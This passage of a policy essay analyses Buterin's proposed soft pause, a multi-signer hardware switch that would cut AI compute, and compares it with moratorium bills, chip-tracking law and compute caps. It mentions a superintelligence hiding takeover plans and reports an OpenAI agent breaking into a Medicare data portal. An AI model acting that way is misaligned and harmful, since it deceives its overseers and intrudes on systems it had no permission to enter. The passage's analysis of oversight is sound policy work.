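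In a later post, summarised by Coinlive, Buterin was open to what he called "anti-data-center populism". He suggested restricting the supply of industrial hardware could be a practical way to delay artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) without creating a dystopia. This goes beyond the 2025 essay, because a limit on supply would slow AI before any emergency. But he thought blocking data centres only in densely populated areas would make little difference, presumably because companies could build them elsewhere.

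Sanders turned his call into a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said the bill would impose an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres. It would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe and effective, that workers shared in the gains, and that AI didn't raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. By then, more than 100 American communities had passed their own moratoriums.

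Sanders and Buterin both want to gain time, but in different ways. The bill's sponsors would stop construction while they write federal rules, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. If American compute would otherwise double every year, a two-year ban on new capacity would leave the country with a quarter of the compute it would have had, but every existing machine would still be running. Buterin's switch would allow construction to continue and could later turn off most of what the world had built. The bill could also keep blocking new data centres because of electricity prices long after any worry about catastrophe had passed.

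The bill's export ban is closer to Buterin's idea of equal treatment than ordinary export controls are, because it depends on a country's safeguards and comes with limits on the United States. It still leaves other countries free to build with their own chips. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. A moratorium in one country can't give him that assurance, but Buterin's shared signatures are meant to, because no company could keep its machines running while its rivals' were off.

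## Could the soft pause be built, and would it buy enough time?

Nobody has built a switch like the one Buterin describes, though some of its parts exist. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Ansari (2026) sorted 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware into four groups, from those governments could use today to those that exist only as ideas. Buterin's simple version needs a register of machines and a way to check where each one is. Ansari thinks engineers could supply both without new basic research. The advanced version needs chips controlled by several signers, which Ansari puts in the group that exists only as ideas.

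### What engineers could build, and when

The location check relies on the speed of light. A server sends a chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Repeating the test from several servers narrows down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, already has a secure area that could answer the puzzles.

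The switch itself is harder to build. The most detailed design, by Petrie, spreads thousands of tiny circuits across a chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. When a circuit's licence runs out, the circuit stops and the chip fails. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has a working prototype. A milder design from the research organisation RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. That would suit Buterin well, because it would cut computing power by 99% while leaving every machine on, so operators could keep a few essential services running.

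Ansari found no prototype for approval by several parties. Nobody has settled who should choose the parties, how they should store their keys, or what a chip should do when one of them doesn't respond.

Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, the switch would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In Buterin's five-year case, superintelligence would arrive in roughly 2030, before the switch was ready, so governments would have to rely on the register and on orders to data centres.

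A well-funded government could probably defeat the protections on any chip it had in a laboratory. Ansari therefore thinks the aim should be to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, because a state that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat.

Chips already in use have no such switch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests adding licences to them by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip. A state could very likely bypass these licences, although security cameras in the data centres could help prevent that.

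Otherwise the world would have to wait for new chips to outnumber the old ones. Suppose total compute doubles every year and every new chip has the switch. If the old chips all stay in use, they would make up half the total after one year and a sixteenth after four. The switch could cut total compute by 90% after a little over three years, but by 99% only after more than six and a half.

Until then, a pause would favour whoever had kept the most old chips. A country with 5% of the world's compute, all of it in old chips, would own everything still running in data centres once the switch had turned off the other 95%. Buterin wants the pause partly to avoid such concentrated power, so the old chips would need to be registered and inspected before anyone used the switch.

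### What American law would require

The closest thing to a legal first step is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Officials could choose from several methods, including location signals and inspections. Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December 2026.

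The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, apparently disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, but the remark fits Ansari's view that location checks are close to ready.

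Rehman's main complaint is that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections, when owners who know the date can move their chips first. A larger gap for Buterin's purposes is that the bill covers chips that go abroad but not those in American data centres. It would therefore help develop the technology he needs, but under the unequal rules he objects to.

### Who would make countries comply?

When a critic said the pause would need military enforcement, Buterin replied that nearly all proposals for dealing with strong AI are difficult, Coinlive reported. That is true, but it only compares the soft pause with other plans, and all of them, including the pause, could fail.

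He could give a better answer by pointing to how concentrated chipmaking is. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, and three companies, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, dominated the business. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among the states that produce the latest chips. Those states could then require built-in controls, including some shared by several parties. Buyers elsewhere would have to accept the controls or go without the chips, and enforcement would not require sending troops to their data centres.

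But then a few producing states would impose the switch on everyone else, while Buterin wants countries to agree to it as equals. Ansari expects many states to refuse a device that lets outsiders turn off their computers, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to share that power among independent countries. The opportunity may also pass, because other countries are trying to make advanced chips themselves. Ansari thinks the controls could take about as long to develop as today's concentration of factories will last.

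If a country that makes 15% of the world's AI chips refuses to join, the cut can't exceed 85%, however well the switch works elsewhere. Sanctions or force might then be the only ways to reach 90%, in which case the critic is right.

### Any one signer can stop everything

The three-signature rule gives each body a veto over the world's AI, so two bodies that depend on the AI industry, or on governments that want to win an AI race, can't outvote a third that has seen something alarming.

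But the veto also makes it easy to start a pause by mistake. Suppose each body has a 2% chance each year of failing to sign for a bad reason, such as a stolen key, a broken computer or a threat against its staff. With three bodies, the chance of an unjustified shutdown is nearly 6% a year and about 45% over ten years. Letting any two signatures keep the machines running would make mistaken shutdowns much rarer, but a real pause would then need two bodies to agree in the middle of a crisis. Another remedy would be to give a body that hasn't signed an extra week, but a dangerous AI could then keep running for that week too.

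Some governments would have a motive to use threats. A government whose companies were losing the AI race would gain from a shutdown that hurt its rivals more than itself. Once a pause had begun, everyone losing money would pressure the body that refused to sign.

The veto is still less dangerous than a power to license AI, because a body that withholds its signature stops its own machines too. It could demand favours in return for signing, but it couldn't use the switch to get ahead of its rivals.

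### How much time the cut would buy

Better methods let developers do the same work with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held during a two-year pause that cut the world's compute by 90%, developers would be back at their old level after about 1.3 years, or 15 months, since 6 to the power 1.3 is roughly 10. A 99% cut would take about 2.6 years to offset.

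Estimates of the rate vary. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at about 3.5-fold a year, which would lengthen the two periods to 1.8 and 3.7 years.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what AI models can do, which gives Buterin's critics more reason to worry. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. About 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do that much work in three months. If the world has the equivalent of ten million such chips, a 99% cut would leave 100,000, and a developer who gathered a third of them could still train a model of that size. A pause would therefore have to stop anyone from collecting the remaining chips in one place.

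The simple arithmetic probably understates the delay, though, because it assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods at the same pace with a tenth of the machines. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to run experiments to learn which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

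(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour stays the same and compute falls tenfold, progress continues at 35% of its old speed. Offsetting the cut then takes 3.6 years instead of 1.3. With a hundredfold cut, progress falls to 13% of its old speed and the cut takes about 20 years to offset. AI systems that do research need compute too, so research labour would also shrink and the delay could be longer. But nobody has observed cuts this large, and a formula for ordinary conditions may not hold so far outside them.

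Some methods also work well only on large training runs. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves about 10% on a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over a decade with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ operations. Developers in a pause would lose some of these gains, but probably not many, because even after a 99% cut in computing power they could still do runs of vastly more than 10¹⁶ operations.

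Some of the progress that a pause delays would also arrive all at once when it ended. In Tadepalli's model, methods would still improve about 3.6-fold during a two-year, 90% cut in computing power, so the same data centres could do about 3.6 times as much as before once the signatures resumed. The pause would help only if defences and safety research had improved by more than that jump could undo.

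### Would a warning come in time?

The soft pause also has to begin before the catastrophe. If there is a 50% chance that a clear warning comes and the signers act on it, and the pause then halves the risk, it removes a quarter of the risk on average. The table compares this with a halt that starts now and is certain to halve the risk.

| Risk if nobody acts | Risk with the soft pause | Risk with a halt now |
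|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 95% | 71% | 47.5% |

If the risk of disaster is 10%, halting now is better than waiting for a warning by 2.5 points. But if a halt adds five points of lock-in risk, as in the earlier example, waiting is better. If the risk of disaster is 95%, halting now is better by nearly 24 points, and the five points hardly matter. People who are almost certain of disaster also tend to expect little warning, since a superintelligence planning to take over would have reason to hide its plans. With a 10% chance of a heeded warning, the pause would lower their estimate of the risk from 95% to only about 90%.

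Many of them also doubt that a year or two would halve the risk. Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown, because he doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe.

Buterin would use the switch if there were signs that an AI close to superintelligence was starting to risk catastrophic damage. It is hard to say which signs would qualify. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of these agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government didn't hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

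None of this stopped AI development. If signers had treated every case as a warning, they might have shut down the world's data centres several times in a year, but if they learned to ignore such cases, they might also ignore one that justified a pause. Buterin's plan would need to require quick reporting of incidents, because a switch that works within a week is of little use when the evidence arrives three months late.

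Signs that AI is speeding up its own development are even harder to interpret. The evaluation group METR studied this at Anthropic. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic's researchers received. An international body would have to choose between such interpretations with less information than METR had.

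One way around this is to agree on the trigger beforehand, so that nobody has to wait for an accident. Kaplan was responding to such a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and write code, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing the limit.

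### A plan that needs no new chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI without waiting for a warning. Companies would record what they use their compute for, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. From January 2027, they would use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research, which is work to make AI more capable. The plan's example company uses 64% for this research, so the cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. The company could use the freed compute to serve customers or study safety.

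Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. That is as long as Buterin's shorter pause, with far less disruption to people who rely on AI services. The plan also needs no new hardware. The AI Futures Project, which published it, has also suggested a stricter version. The first option in its *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary legal ban on improving the most advanced models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run existing ones.

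The cap's weak point is verification. Someone has to decide which work counts as capabilities research, and a company could mislabel some of it or do it on machines rented elsewhere. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, though they think further checks could limit the error to about 6%. Buterin's switch would stop all machines, including those used by armies, so nobody would need to check what each one was doing. The cap covers only companies that accept it or whose government imposes it.

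Larsen and Dean call a year "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and would use it to set up a longer-lasting agreement. A year would also be too short to develop Buterin's chips and get them into wide use, which would take at least five and a half years. But the two plans could work together, because audited records of how companies use their compute would give Buterin's three signers some of the evidence they would otherwise lack.
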